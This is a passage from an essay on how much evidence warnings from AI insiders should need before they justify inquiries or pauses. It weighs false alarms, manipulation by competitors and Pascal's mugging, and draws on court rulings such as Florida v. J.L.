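Courts already require stronger evidence for more serious steps. Easterbrook noted that a search warrant requires less than an even chance of finding something, so an anonymous informant may be enough to justify a search but not a fraud suit. He applied the same reasoning to Baxter, which by his account heard of the Brazilian fraud in May 2004 and investigated for two months before telling investors in July. He thought this was prudent, because knowing enough to start an investigation is "a very great distance from convincing proof". AI companies can fairly ask for the same time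 to look into an alarming test result, although Baxter's delay put investors' money at risk and theirs might put other people in danger.

The costs are as open to dispute as the probabilities. An inquiry that exposed trade secrets or security flaws might cost 5 instead of 1, which would raise its threshold to 20%, inside the range for the Axios report. A government that expects AI to bring huge benefits would put the cost of a pause far above 20. Davila Montenegro argues that a credible mechanism for severe harm can justify precautions, such as independent evaluation and restrictions on consequential actions, before anyone has a precise probability. Both cost much less than stopping development.

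### False alarms and manipulation

Because the threshold is only 4%, most inquiries will find nothing. Among the 1,000 companies in the running example, sincere insiders warn about 240, and 180 of those have no hidden danger. The 240 inquiries cost 240 and avert 60 × 25, or 1,500, in harm, so they are worthwhile despite the false alarms. An audience that starts at 10% is already above the threshold, so it should want routine inspections even without warnings. For that audience, a warning mainly helps inspectors decide where to look first.

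Manipulation is a bigger problem for an audience that initially thinks hidden dangers are less common. Suppose it thinks that only 2% of the 1,000 companies have one. Sincere insiders would then warn about 12 of the 20 dangerous companies and 196 of the others. Inquiries into all 208 would cost 208 and avert harm worth 300. But once people know that any warning brings an inquiry, competitors and campaigners have a reason to issue warnings too. If they warned about every company, the 1,000 inquiries would cost 1,000 and avert harm worth only 500.

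The Supreme Court faced this argument in *Florida v. J.L.*, when Florida and the federal government wanted the police to have more freedom to act on tips about guns. Ginsburg, writing for the Court, refused to create an exception for firearms because it would have let anyone who wanted to harass a neighbour set off a search with one anonymous call.

Inquirers can make manipulation harder without raising the threshold for everyone. They can begin with an easy step, such as privately asking the insider for their name, their job and how they know, and drop the case if the answers are poor. They can require a statement under oath, which should deter liars. They can also keep the inquiry confidential until it finds something, which removes most of what a competitor would hope to gain from a false report. These steps don't prevent false alarms from insiders who are sincere but mistaken.

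### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

More troublingly, the formula for thresholds means that anyone who can convince an audience that the possible harm is large enough hardly needs evidence, and human extinction is about as large a harm as anyone can name. If a pause would avert a loss of 40 million instead of 40, it would be worthwhile at a probability of one in two million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

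An audience shouldn't ignore every very small probability, as some people suggest. Aviation regulators rightly require failures that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure with component tests and decades of flight records, but nobody has comparable data on extinction by AI. Someone who puts its probability at one in a billion can't defend that figure against one in a trillion. Multiplying such a guess by an enormous harm gives a result that depends almost entirely on the guess.

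Pausing also carries a tiny chance of disaster. A long pause might delay a medicine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic, or let a government that cares less about safety take the lead. If a one-in-two-million chance of disaster is enough to require a pause, a similar chance of disaster from pausing is enough to forbid it. An audience needs evidence to tell which chance is larger, so it still has to ask what the insider saw.

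An audience can sensibly require some sign that a warning is reliable before considering the size of the harm, because otherwise a bluffer does best by naming the largest harm possible. The Supreme Court applied this rule to an anonymous tip about a gun in *Florida v. J.L.*, but Justice Ginsburg's opinion declined to say whether it would also apply to a report of someone carrying a bomb. Most people would probably want the police to respond to a bomb report by approaching the person and looking in the bag, but not by closing the city for a month.

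Most warnings from AI insiders don't depend on tiny probabilities. Hubinger and Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and even 1% would be far above the risk that regulators accept for aircraft. Critics who think these estimates are a thousand times too high disagree with the insiders about the evidence, and an audience can use the six questions to examine that disagreement. The case for an inquiry doesn't need astronomical numbers either, since it holds with a loss of 25 and a probability of 4%. An audience should be suspicious of a demand for a drastic step that rests only on the size of the possible harm, as Pascal should have been of the mugger.
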